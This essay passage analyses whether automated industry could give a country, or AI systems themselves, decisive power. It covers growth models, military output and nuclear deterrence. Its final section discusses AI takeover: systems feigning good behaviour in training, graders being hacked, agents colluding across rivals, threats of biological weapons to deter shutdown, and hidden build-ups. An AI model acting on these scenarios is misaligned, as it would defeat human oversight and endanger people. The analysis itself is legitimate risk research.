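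Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use teaches developers how to improve the AI. Copying and saturation work against this and shrink both gaps. If hardware is plentiful and AI doesn't directly speed up its own improvement, the lead grows when

*β* × *ρ* > *λ*ₓ × *λ*_z

where *β* measures how much wider use improves the AI, *ρ* how much better AI widens its use, and the two *λ*s how fast each gap shrinks by itself. If both gaps shrink by 20 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. With *β* and *ρ* both at 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades. At 0.3 each, it is 0.09 and the lead grows.

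Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Head starts lasted between 3 and 24 months.

| Head start | Leader becomes 100 times as rich within 20 years (investment responds slowly) | The same (investment responds fast) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 46% |
| 6 months | 45% | 53% |
| 12 months | 46% | 57% |
| 24 months | 58% | 62% |

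The two sides converged in only about a fifth of the simulations, however long the head start was. In the rest, the gap was widening but hadn't reached a hundredfold, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

These percentages depend on which values Sytsma allowed, so they are not probabilities. The most important parameter measures how strongly a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. Sytsma let it vary from −0.30 to 0.50, and so assumed that AI speeds up its own improvement across five-eighths of the range. Such self-improvement was present in 96 per cent of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap. The upper limit of 0.50 comes partly from Davidson's work with Daniel Eth, so the model's support for Davidson's view is not fully independent.

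In the process most like exponential manufacturing, the leader spends its extra income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI and earn still more. This loop accounted for only 80 of the 2,024 simulations with a hundredfold gap. In this model, reinvestment alone can produce dominance but rarely does within 20 years. But the model doesn't include robot factories that copy themselves, so it may understate how fast a lead in physical industry could grow.

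Sytsma also tested what a follower could still do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and construction prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent with it. Acting earlier raised the 12 per cent to about 25 per cent. Limiting the leader's access to foreign markets was much less effective. The model leaves out alliances, which might make such restrictions easier to organise or easier to evade.

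### Running out of land

A leading country that stays within its borders eventually runs out of room. The United States and China each have about 6 per cent of the world's land. If either covered all its land with Binder's thin solar panels, it would get about 360 terawatts at the output he expects, 20 times what the whole world uses now. Covering a tenth would provide twice the world's current use, easily enough for a commanding lead over countries that have barely begun.

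But the rest of the world has almost 16 times as much land as either of them. If every country eventually filled its land with the same panels, the leader's share of solar power would fall to about 6 per cent. A head start on Earth is therefore temporary unless the leader uses it to gain control of other territory, the oceans or space.

Land is an even tighter limit for a small actor. To match the world's current energy use with these panels, a company would need about 450,000 square kilometres of sunny land, roughly the area of Sweden. It could not obtain that much without the consent of at least one government. Minerals are less of an obstacle. Binder points out that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, and that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base once they no longer need workers.

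Forethought considers expanding into space the most important way to make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would be far ahead of everyone who stayed on Earth. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of these resources, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything. But a country with 90 per cent of output would need only a proportional share to keep its lead, even after technology stopped improving and other countries caught up technologically. Since space industry would start from almost nothing, rivals on Earth might have decades to respond.

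### The United States and China

The two largest economies would need much shorter head starts than a small actor. The table uses Forethought's figures for each country's share of world output and assumes that only one country automates while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent a year.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world output | about 25% | about 20% |
| Time to equal the rest of the world, doubling every year | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |
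| The same, including the change-over | about 6 years | about 7 years |

The last row, which applies Binder's estimates for American energy output to both countries, is more realistic because neither has yet built the machine industry needed for yearly doubling. It would be hard to keep a rival from copying anything important for six years.

Total output is also a poor guide to which country would complete the transition first, because it includes restaurants and clinics as well as machine tools. China had over 40 per cent of the world's industrial robots in 2024, makes nearly all humanoid robots and can build factories quickly, as Tesla's Shanghai plant showed. Acemoglu thinks the United States still leads in large language models.

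The longer industry takes to double, the more an existing industrial base matters compared with a lead in AI. If China began with twice as much of the equipment that limits growth, it would be one doubling ahead. With yearly doubling, the United States would need a one-year lead in AI to cancel this out. With monthly doubling, a one-year lead would allow 12 doublings, enough to make up for a 4,096-fold disadvantage in equipment.

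## From industrial output to military dominance

The sixth premise is that whichever country pulled ahead could turn its output into power over its rivals. Binder thinks it could. He expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones, while needing no people to build them and ever fewer soldiers to use them. A country with few people might then have far more firepower than a populous one. The advantage a country would need depends on its aim. Beating a country without nuclear weapons in a long war would take a much smaller one than forcing a nuclear-armed country to submit.

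### Output and victory in long wars

The Second World War is the best case for the view that the side with greater industrial output wins wars. Jeffrey Fear calls it a "war of factories" in the *Cambridge History of WWII* (2015). By 1944, the Allied economies together were about three times the size of the Axis economies. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built about 163,000 aircraft that year, while Germany and Japan built about 68,000.

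American industry grew slowly during the Second World War by the standards of exponential manufacturing. According to *McNair Paper Number 50* (1996), a study of wartime industry, national output rose by 52 per cent between 1939 and 1944, and industrial output tripled. Employers could draw on millions of unemployed people and on women new to factory work. Industry that doubled every year would triple in 19 months, and industry that doubled every two weeks would triple in 22 days.

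*McNair Paper 50* describes American logistics as probably the major reason for the Allied victory in the Second World War. But a moderate advantage in output can take years to bring victory. At the start of the First World War, the Entente had 1.8 times the output of Germany and its allies, and the fighting still lasted more than four years.

The war in Ukraine has been similar. NATO officials estimated in early 2024 that Russia was making about 3 million artillery shells a year, while the United States and Europe could make about 1.2 million for Ukraine. Ukraine made up part of the difference with drones. Its government reported making over 2 million in 2024 and planned more than 4 million for 2025. Drones now cause an estimated 70 per cent of casualties, according to UnHerd. Vision of Humanity puts Russia's dead and wounded at about 1.4 million. Russia's lead of two and a half to one in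 shells did not bring it a quick victory, because Ukraine could switch to another weapon. Drones are also hard to monopolise. *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) describes states and armed groups racing to mass-produce them.

Larger advantages matter more than in proportion to their size. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester explained why in 1916. If every weapon can fire at every enemy weapon, the larger force lands more hits and also spreads the enemy's hits over more targets. Its fighting strength is then

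strength = quality of each weapon × (number of weapons)²

If weapons can only fight one against one, a side's strength rises just in proportion to how many it has. The table shows what share of its weapons the larger side loses in destroying all of the enemy's, if both sides' weapons are equally good.

| Advantage in numbers | Losses if all can fire at once | Losses if they fight one against one |
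|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 25% | 67% |
| 2 to 1 | 13% | 50% |
| 4 to 1 | 3% | 25% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.5% | 10% |

In the first case, a side outnumbered four to one would need weapons 16 times as good to be equal. Real battles probably fall between the two columns. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, which applies Lanchester's equations to drones, says the larger side has to gather its troops to take ground, but cheap drones kill troops who gather in one place. The army therefore has to spread out, gather briefly and spread out again. Machines would face the same problem, though their owner might mind the losses less.

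### Growing first and arming later

A factory that is making weapons can't also be building more factories, so a fast-growing country has to choose when to arm. If its industry can double every year and it wants as many weapons as possible in five years, it does best to build only factories for about three and a half years and only weapons for the last 17 months. This gives it 3.4 times as many new weapons as making weapons for all five years.

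The drawback of waiting to arm is that the country has no new weapons for the first three and a half years, while a rival that armed from the start already has a large stock. If industry doubled every two weeks, the country could wait until about three weeks before it needed the weapons, so its rival might have almost no warning that the country was arming.

This assumes that factories can switch to weapons at once and that armed forces know how to use them. *Engines of Power*, a study of how electricity changed warfare, gives a reason to doubt this. It found that electrification raised the capacity to produce weapons, but that electrical inventions took many decades to spread through the armed forces. Automated forces could surely learn faster, since every machine could receive the same new software, but someone would still have to find out which tactics worked.

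### Why larger economies lose

The United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan to opponents with a tiny fraction of its output. It could win almost any battle, but its opponents cared more about the outcome and could wait until American voters tired of the war. Strategy, weather, disease and luck have also decided wars against the richer side.

Automation would weaken some of these explanations. Voters might tolerate a long war if their side lost only machines, and the cost would be trivial to an economy that had grown a hundredfold. But governing a hostile population takes information and cooperation as well as firepower. An occupier with billions of drones might get the information by watching everyone, though nobody has tried this on such a scale.

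Some defeats of larger economies are less puzzling than they look, because gross output is a poor measure of what a state can spend on war. China had one of the world's largest economies in 1839, when Britain attacked it in the First Opium War, but most of its output went to feeding its people. In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that net resources, what remains after a country has met the costs of feeding, policing and protecting its population, predict the winners of wars better than gross output does. Since nobody measures net resources directly, he used a substitute:

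GDP × GDP per person

If two countries have the same GDP but one has ten times as many people, the less populous country scores ten times as high.

Automation could increase the surplus available for military use by a larger factor than it increases total output. If output is 100 and people consume 80, about the share they consume today, 20 remains. If machines raise output to 800 and people still consume 80, 720 remains. Output has risen eightfold, but the surplus the state could use has risen 36-fold, before subtracting the upkeep of the machines. If people consumed four-fifths of the new output too, the surplus would rise only eightfold. Comparisons of total output may therefore understate the military lead of a country that automates first, particularly if its rulers don't share the gains.

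Budgets can also mislead. Fix (2026), in *The Business of War and the Mismeasurement of Military Might*, objects to ranking armed forces by spending, because spending records only the income that flows to them. The United States looks much weaker by physical measures than by spending. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, and American factories installed 32,200, according to Vision of Humanity. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, thinks much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence and industrial sectors.

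### Whether twice the output means a 30-year lead

A richer country might also have better weapons. Davidson and MacAskill associate having twice a rival's GDP with a 30-year technological lead, which they say would be enough for military dominance. If output doubles about every 30 years, the rival would need about 30 years to reach the richer country's current output, and the richer country would already have the weapons its rival would have by then.

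The rule clearly fails for countries today. The American economy is eight times the size of Britain's, which is three doublings, so the rule would put the United States 90 years ahead. But Britain's weapons are far more modern than those of the 1930s. Most of the economic gap comes from America's larger population, and Britain can buy or copy most new technology.

The rule could still hold after full automation under three conditions:

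- **The extra output comes from better technology,** not just from more factories.
- **The rival cannot copy the technology in time.** With yearly doubling, a leader with twice the output may be only one year ahead on the same path, so a rival that stole its designs within months could nearly keep up. With doubling every two weeks, the leader is only two weeks ahead, but hardly anyone could copy a weapon so quickly.
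- **The technology reaches the armed forces.** Armies today keep aircraft and tanks for decades. In an economy that doubled every year, at least half of all machines would be less than a year old, so the forces could be much more modern throughout.

Davidson and MacAskill's claim is therefore most plausible when growth is fast and relies on inventions that the leader can keep secret.

The Gulf War of 1991 shows what a long technological lead might achieve. The American-led coalition lost about 300 people, while Iraq probably lost tens of thousands. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses this war as a comparison in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, and puts the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years. But the coalition also had far greater resources, and the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that its technology was so effective partly because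 the Iraqi army made serious mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly. A more competent opponent with equally old weapons would have done better.

An opinion piece in The Free Press points out that Germany was usually the first to field the most advanced weapons of the Second World War, apart from the atom bomb, and the Allies still beat it with inferior weapons that they could mass-produce. This is a good argument against relying on a lead of a few years in a few weapons, but it has less force against a lead of decades in everything.

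Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues for caution on more general grounds, that war is so competitive that opponents adapt, which limits the easy victories available to even a perfect intelligence. But adaptation takes time. A rival might adjust to new weapons that appeared every year, but if they appeared every few weeks, it would still be responding to the previous ones when the next arrived.

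### Nuclear deterrence

The strongest reason to doubt that industrial output brings military dominance is that a nuclear-armed country can lose every conventional battle and still destroy its enemy's cities with missiles launched from submarines. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side attacks because the other could retaliate. This deterrence depends directly on how many warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets, not on the size of the two economies.

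*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can also cancel their nuclear deterrents. A new generation of drones, or cyberweapons that destroy a country's infrastructure, might bring subnuclear dominance. A decisive strategic advantage, the lead needed to dominate all others, would require a strategic monopoly.

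The standard for a strategic monopoly is extremely high. Suppose that a rival has 1,000 warheads and that each has the same independent chance of getting through:

| Destroyed before launch | Share of the rest intercepted | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 90% | 5 | over 99% |
| 99% | 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.1 | 10% |

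Warheads don't fail independently, which makes matters worse for the attacker. If the attacker missed a single submarine carrying 80 warheads and had a 99 per cent chance of intercepting each one, there would still be a 55 per cent chance that at least one arrived. The attacker would also have to trust these figures without having tested the whole system.

#### Where more production would help

Factories could help most with missile defence. If each interceptor has an independent 50 per cent chance of hitting, firing 14 at each of 1,000 warheads would give a 94 per cent chance of stopping them all. That would take 14,000 interceptors, or 154,000 if each warhead travelled with ten convincing decoys. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to protect its territory from long-range missiles. Aschenbrenner imagines that robot factories could produce billions of drones and millions of interceptors,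 which is more than either figure. But extra interceptors would not help if they all missed for the same reason, such as a blinded radar. The rival could also use cruise missiles or smuggle a bomb in by ship.

Finding submarines is partly a matter of numbers too. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres. If an underwater drone could detect a submarine within 10 kilometres, a little over a million drones could watch the whole area. With a range of 1 kilometre, it would take about 115 million. That increase would require 6.6 more doublings of production, which would take 6.6 years at one doubling a year, or 13 weeks at one every two weeks. The drones would also need power and a way to report what they found, and the rival could destroy them or confuse them with decoys.

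Better science might matter more than greater numbers. OpenAI asks readers to suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. By 2040, military science would have advanced by a century in ten years. Sensing would then be 50 years beyond the level planners expect when America's new Columbia-class submarines retire, and the last of the twelve would not yet have been deployed. This case is hypothetical and isn't evidence that the oceans will become transparent, but it does show that navies, which plan submarines decades ahead, are poorly prepared for that possibility.

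Hendrycks and colleagues list other threats to deterrence, including AI systems that locate mobile missile launchers and a "fog of war machine" that hides a state's intentions behind elaborate deceptions. Such a machine could also help the weaker side by hiding its launchers or inventing false ones. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that even very capable AI would struggle to make a state confident enough to risk a disarming strike, because it would have to find submarines and mobile launchers and stop nearly every surviving missile, all at once.

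That seems right if doubling takes a year. The rival would see the sensors and interceptors go into service over several years, and it could build more warheads, disperse them, or prepare to launch at the first warning, which would also raise the risk of accidental nuclear war. If doubling took weeks, the leader might complete its defences before the rival had added a single submarine. The rival's existing weapons would still be a threat on the first day, so fast production would succeed only if the leader could already solve the detection problems.

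Nuclear deterrence also protects only some of a state's interests. A state can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent its own conquest, but the threat is hardly credible as a way to stop a rival from taking over its export markets, controlling the seabed or claiming most of space. A leading power might gain a great deal through such steps without giving its rivals enough reason to use their weapons.

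### Attacking before the lead is complete

Rivals that expected to fall too far behind to catch up might try to stop the leader early. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to happen with AI projects, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In this standoff, states would hold back from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project.

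The sabotage could begin with spying and secret damage, such as tampering with training data or model weights. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants could follow, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a state could protect itself. Building the data centres underground could take three to five times as long and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend keeping the standoff stable through clear rules about escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules.

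Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. A nuclear power only has to promise retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence, against a country that had attacked nobody. Jason Ross Arnold has argued that rivals might be unable to tell when a project was close to superintelligence, since an important advance could come from better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. They might then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

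#### Whether it applies to factories

Mines, smelters and power plants are easier to observe because they are hard to hide from satellites. Suppose rivals could detect a new industrial complex once it used 100 megawatts, and it would threaten them once it used one terawatt, about one-eighteenth of present world energy use. That growth would take 13.3 doublings. Rivals would have about 13 years of warning if the complex doubled every year, but only about six months if it doubled every two weeks.

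Knowing what the factories are for is harder, because the same steelworks could supply apartment blocks or warships. Forethought considers economic growth an interesting route to dominance because the leader would not have to act aggressively or break any international norms. Governments would therefore need to agree on a limit, perhaps on energy use or the number of robots, and a fast-growing country would have little reason to accept one.

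Factories are also more numerous than the largest data centres, and an industry that can copy itself can also rebuild after an attack, so an attacker would have to strike repeatedly. Destroying 90 per cent of the industry would set it back by 3.3 doublings, which is more than three years if it doubles annually but less than seven weeks if it doubles every two weeks.

During the Second World War, German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944 despite Allied bombing. It collapsed only after the Allies concentrated on oil and railways and began to overrun German territory. An automated economy would have similar weak points, such as chip plants and factories that make large electrical transformers. It would be most vulnerable early in the transition, when only a few factories could make the machines that the rest of the economy depended on, but that is also when rivals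 would have the weakest evidence of a threat. Rivals could cut off supplies instead of bombing, which would be less dangerous. One reader of Forethought's article thinks a small nation with a long enough head start in AI could easily outgrow the rest of the world, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

The precedents for preventive attack are mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both got the bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons.

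The United States and China, the two leading candidates for an industrial explosion, both have nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence would protect whichever country fell behind from conquest, but it would also protect the leader's factories from the other's missiles. An attack on automated factories in a remote desert might kill nobody, which would make it more tempting, but the attacker could not be sure that the response would be equally mild. Secret sabotage is less risky but also does less damage.

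If industrial output takes a year to double, rivals would probably have time to try embargoes, negotiations and sabotage before considering anything worse. If it takes weeks, attacks on the factories would come too late to achieve much. A state that feared this outcome would have to act before the factories started multiplying, and its main targets would be the laboratories and data centres designing them.

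## Whether AI systems could seize power by this route

A state that outbuilt its rivals with automated factories would have AI systems running most of its industry and perhaps its weapons. Those systems might not stay loyal to it. The argument that they could seize power for themselves has five premises of its own:

1. Some AI systems pursue aims that their operators would reject.
2. These systems direct factories, robots or people.
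3. Production no longer depends on human cooperation.
4. People either don't notice the build-up or don't oppose it in time.
5. Its output is enough to defeat everyone who resists.

A separate danger is that people could lose their influence without any seizure of power, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

### Whether AI systems would want to

The first premise concerns the aims of AI systems, not factories. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Shulman, who advised Davidson on his early work about AI and growth, explains why it might be true. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good behaviour, but they can't directly see the aims behind it. A system that aimed for control would have good reason to behave well during training, since its developers would otherwise change it. In the first half of the interview, Shulman compares this to King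 Lear, who gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him most and learned what they really thought of him once he had no power left. In 2023, he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at about one in four or one in five, based on personal judgement rather than calculation.

There is now some evidence of AI systems acting without permission. AI 2027, a fictional scenario that forecasters published in 2025, cites a real case in which OpenAI's models hacked the system that graded them to get higher scores. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's case involved hundreds of agents.

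These incidents show that AI agents sometimes do things that nobody authorised, and that large numbers of them can cooperate in doing so. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI agents have a lasting desire for power. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated OpenAI's case and thought the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Because the incidents involved computer networks rather than manufacturing, they provide almost no evidence about the second and third premises.

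### Four versions of the argument

In Shulman's main version, people have lost control of their AI systems without realising it, and keep building robots because everything seems to be going well. One day their automated army doesn't obey an order.

This version relies on very fast production. Shulman told Patel that human workers under AI direction would build the first robots, partly in converted car factories. The car industry makes over 60 million cars a year, and he estimates that the same mass would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. In less than a year, robots would do more physical work than people, and their number would then double every few months. He leaves out molecular manufacturing because he thinks he can reach similar conclusions without it.

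The estimate of a billion robots seems far too high. The car industry's revenue is a little over $2 trillion a year, so a billion robots for the same money would have to cost about $2,000 each. At Binder's assumed price of $30,000, the same money would buy about 67 million. Shulman expects AI and mass production to cut costs greatly, but costs would have to fall 15-fold to close this gap. Binder's model of the changeover has only a little over 20 million robots after four years.

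AI 2027 has two endings, and in the one where the race between the United States and China continues, production is slower at first. An American AI system with aims of its own persuades the armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and people who have lost their jobs build factories following its instructions. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month, about 20 times the rate at which the world's factories installed industrial robots in 2025. An isolated zone economy would double in about a year, and trade with the rest of the economy makes it grow faster. By 2030 robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and that year the AI systems kill nearly everyone.

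In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems no more intelligent than people could win by force of numbers. He gives no doubling time for factories. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running a copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computers that trained it could then run roughly 300 million copies for a year. These copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers. The starting number is very uncertain, because it would fall to about 3 million if each copy needed 100 times as much computing.

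Karnofsky's AI copies have no bodies, but he expects people to connect them to robots and weapons because it would be profitable. His argument therefore depends on how fast people choose to build robots, though it could still hold if that took decades.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the argument that relies least on factories. They think a superintelligence would defeat people as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. In their illustrative story, as described in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, an AI system considers many ways to gain power and then releases a contagious virus that seems mild. Such an attack doesn't depend on how fast factories can double, though that speed does affect what the AI system could do afterwards.

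### While AI systems still need people

An AI system can't keep its power for long if its computers stop working. In an interview with Collier, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could maintain and expand itself after every human had died. This would require closure across a whole economy with no human labour, so the AI systems would have to run power plants, repair whatever broke, mine new materials and make their own chips.

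AI systems are a long way from that. Few if any robots can fix overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, as quoted by one of its readers. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless considers self-sufficiency plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in Collier's interview, thinks it may never come. Five years seems very short given how badly robots assembled furniture in early 2026. Even once robots could do every job, someone would still have to build enough of them to run the mines, chip plants and power stations.

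Until then, people can withhold what the AI systems need. How quickly this would work depends on what they withhold:

- **Electricity.** Computers stop almost at once without power, unless they have batteries or generators. Those last only as long as their charge or fuel.
- **Transport and repairs.** Fuel and spare parts would run out over weeks or months, and broken cables would stay broken.
- **Chips.** If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after six and a half years. Withholding new chips would stop growth quickly, but it would take years to shut down what already existed.

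People would therefore lose their fastest means of control once AI systems could run and defend their own power plants, perhaps long before those systems could make advanced chips. Shulman thinks the systems would be most vulnerable early on, while they still depended on large, easily identified data centres. But he thinks the concentrated supply chain is useful mainly because it gives governments a chance to regulate AI before anything goes wrong.

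People and AI systems would also depend on each other. If AI systems ran the power grid, food distribution and hospitals, switching them off could kill many people. In AI 2027, senior officials come to rely on their AI adviser so much that losing it would feel disabling, even before the robot economy exists. People might therefore find it too harmful to withhold their cooperation well before AI systems could do without it. They could keep their leverage for longer by maintaining ways to run essential services without AI, although this would be expensive and competitors might not bother.

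### A doubling time of a year or of two weeks

Suppose people notice something wrong with an automated industry and need time to agree on a response. The table shows how much the industry grows while they decide.

| Time taken to respond | Growth if it doubles every year | Growth if it doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.3% | 41% |
| 1 month | 6% | 4.5-fold |
| 6 months | 41% | 8,192-fold |
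| 2 years | 4-fold | more than the Earth has room for |

With yearly doubling, governments could investigate for six months and still face much the same problem. They could compare energy statistics, send inspectors, pass laws, or replace a suspect AI system. Negotiating a treaty would be harder but still possible. This assumes they would want to act, and a boom that made voters richer would give them many reasons to wait.

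If manufacturing capacity doubled every two weeks, almost any response that began after a warning would come too late. People would have to decide in advance what would trigger a shutdown, who could order it and how to carry it out without the AI system's help. They would also have to accept false alarms, since they would have no time to check whether a warning was real.

However, an industry is unlikely to begin at the faster speed, because Binder estimates that the first doubling during the change-over would take four or five years. Only untested designs, such as his thin solar film or molecular machines, might double in weeks. Unless an AI system could develop these in secret, people would therefore see several years of rapid but manageable growth before it became too fast for them to respond.

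### Hidden and granted build-ups

An AI system that built an industry in secret would face all the problems of a small actor. If its industry doubled every year, a small actor would need a head start of more than eight years over a large rival. The AI system would also have to avoid attention while buying machinery and using a great deal of energy. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that such an industry would be difficult to hide because it would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. Building underground would conceal it better but would rule out solar power.

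An industry far smaller than that would still be easy to notice. One per cent of the world's current energy use is 180 gigawatts, roughly the output of 180 large nuclear reactors. An underground industry using this much power would have to release the same amount of heat at the surface.

Karnofsky thinks AI systems could start with a modest amount of property that was safe from shutdown, since a large population of them might fit in a small space. That is plausible for computing, because one building can hold a lot of computing power. But the building would still need chips and electricity from outside, and its computers couldn't mine ore or smelt steel.

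Being seen is much less of a problem for the AI systems if people willingly give them the factories. In Shulman's main version and in AI 2027, everyone can see the robots, and most people are pleased with them. The owners want profits, the generals want weapons, and each country fears falling behind its rival. Satellite images of a new steelworks would not reveal the aims of the AI system running it.

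AI systems also wouldn't have to start small if people gave them control of existing industry. A hidden industry that began with 0.01 per cent of world output would have to double a little over 12 times to reach half of today's output. If people had already let AI systems run a tenth of the economy, the systems would need only 2.3 doublings, and if people had handed over half, they would need none. Nor would the systems have to build a small industry that could make all its own parts, because they would take over the supply chains that people had already built.

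The granted version is therefore much more plausible as engineering, but it requires people to hand over control of nearly everything without keeping a reliable way to take it back. Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give a single AI system control of all the robots. Shulman replied that in his scenario computer security has already failed, so formally dividing up control makes little difference. That answers the objection only if the failure is widespread and nobody discovers it during the years of building. A slower industrial explosion would make discovery more likely, because people would have longer to test the systems and the systems would have more chances to make a mistake that exposed them.

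Competition could shorten that time. Shulman suggests that a country one or two years ahead in AI might hold back from building dangerous robot armies, because it could still build them later if it had to. When its rivals got close, it might take the risk. So a secure lead for one country could make an AI takeover less likely, though it would also make that country more likely to dominate others.

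### Rival AI systems

AI systems might not all act together. Different companies and governments will own different systems, and some of these might defend people against the others. Many critics therefore find a takeover implausible, since people have often kept a powerful group in check by supporting its rivals.

Cold Takes accepts that a balance of power would help against a single hostile system, but not if AI systems in general had aims different from people's and chose to cooperate with each other. In AI 2027, for example, the Chinese system realises what its American rival is doing, but it wants power too, so it makes a deal with the rival and warns nobody. If it had been loyal to its operators, the story would probably have ended differently.

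The value of rivals therefore depends on whether the same things go wrong with all of them. Suppose five developers each have a 20 per cent chance of producing a disloyal system. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five systems are disloyal is about 0.03 per cent. If all five developers use the same flawed training method, that chance could be as high as 20 per cent. Developers copy one another's methods, so the risks are surely not independent, but nobody knows how closely they are related. Governments could reduce this danger by making sure the systems guarding important factories come from developers with different methods.

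Disloyal systems could disagree with one another too. Shulman points out that some might want to act early, because newer systems would soon replace them. An early attempt would be more likely to fail, and it would warn people while they still controlled the power supply. He also calls the conspirators' position "astonishingly difficult". People can ask AI systems for plans to detect and suppress a rebellion and reward the best plans, so the conspirators would have to keep helping people defend against them.

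Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as scattered cases of AI systems being caught stealing or lying, but doubts that people would stop using AI because of them, and so far they haven't. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless isolated attacks and then rise up together when they see a chance of winning. But revolutionaries usually know that others share their grievances, whereas an AI system might find it hard to tell which other systems would join it.

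Loyal AI systems would also need factories. Defenders who started building three months after their opponents, with equal resources, would be only 16 per cent behind if industrial capacity doubled every year, but behind by a factor of 90 if it doubled every two weeks. Loyal systems would therefore be far more useful if they already ran a large share of industry when the trouble began.

### Learning from the physical world

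An AI system could plan very well and still fail to keep a mine running. Much of what workers know about old pumps and leaking furnaces is not written in any manual, and experiments with materials take time. An AI system trying to build an industry in secret would have to learn all this from its own mistakes, any of which might expose it.

If people allowed the build-up, they would do much of the teaching. AI systems would learn from millions of workplaces at once as they directed human workers through phones and headsets, and the owners would pay for the failed experiments. Slow learning would then delay a takeover but not prevent it.

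Running an industry alongside people doesn't show that it can survive without them. An AI system might discover only after a takeover that it had overlooked a supplier who made an essential seal by hand. It could reduce this risk by first operating whole regions without human workers for several years, which the owners might welcome because it would save on wages. A cautious system would want to wait for the results. In AI 2027, the AI systems wait unusually long before they attack because each month makes them more certain of success. A trial lasting several years would give people time to discover the systems' aims, if they were still investigating them.

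### Ways to gain power without factories

Manufacturing speed would matter less if AI systems could seize power without making much. Shulman thinks biological weapons depend less on large equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction. An AI system that could credibly threaten to use them might deter governments from shutting it down, much as a small nuclear power deters attack. Patel suggested that governments would rather let most of their people die than lose power for good. Shulman answered that leaders would have to choose between certain death now and promises that might be kept, and that some would accept the promises.

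AI systems might also gain human allies. Shulman compares them to the Spanish conquerors of Mexico, who were few but had better weapons and formed the centre of an alliance against the Aztecs. Most of the soldiers who overthrew the empire were local people, whom the Spanish later subjugated as well. An AI system could similarly offer technology to countries that had fallen behind. AI 2027 relies instead on an AI adviser that lobbies better than any human.

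The need for people still limits what AI systems could do by these means. If they killed most people before they could run the power grid themselves, they would soon lose electricity. Shulman describes one exception. If AI systems had a seed from which they could regrow an industry, they might accept the destruction of everything else. He acknowledges that such a seed would have to be very large with today's technology. The exception is therefore most worrying if molecular machines or some other compact technology turns out to work.

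Threats, bribes and persuasion don't have this problem, because the people who give in can keep running the power plants. An AI system could gain a great deal of power this way without robot factories. Its hold would be less secure, since it would depend on millions of workers, any of whom might refuse or quietly sabotage the equipment.

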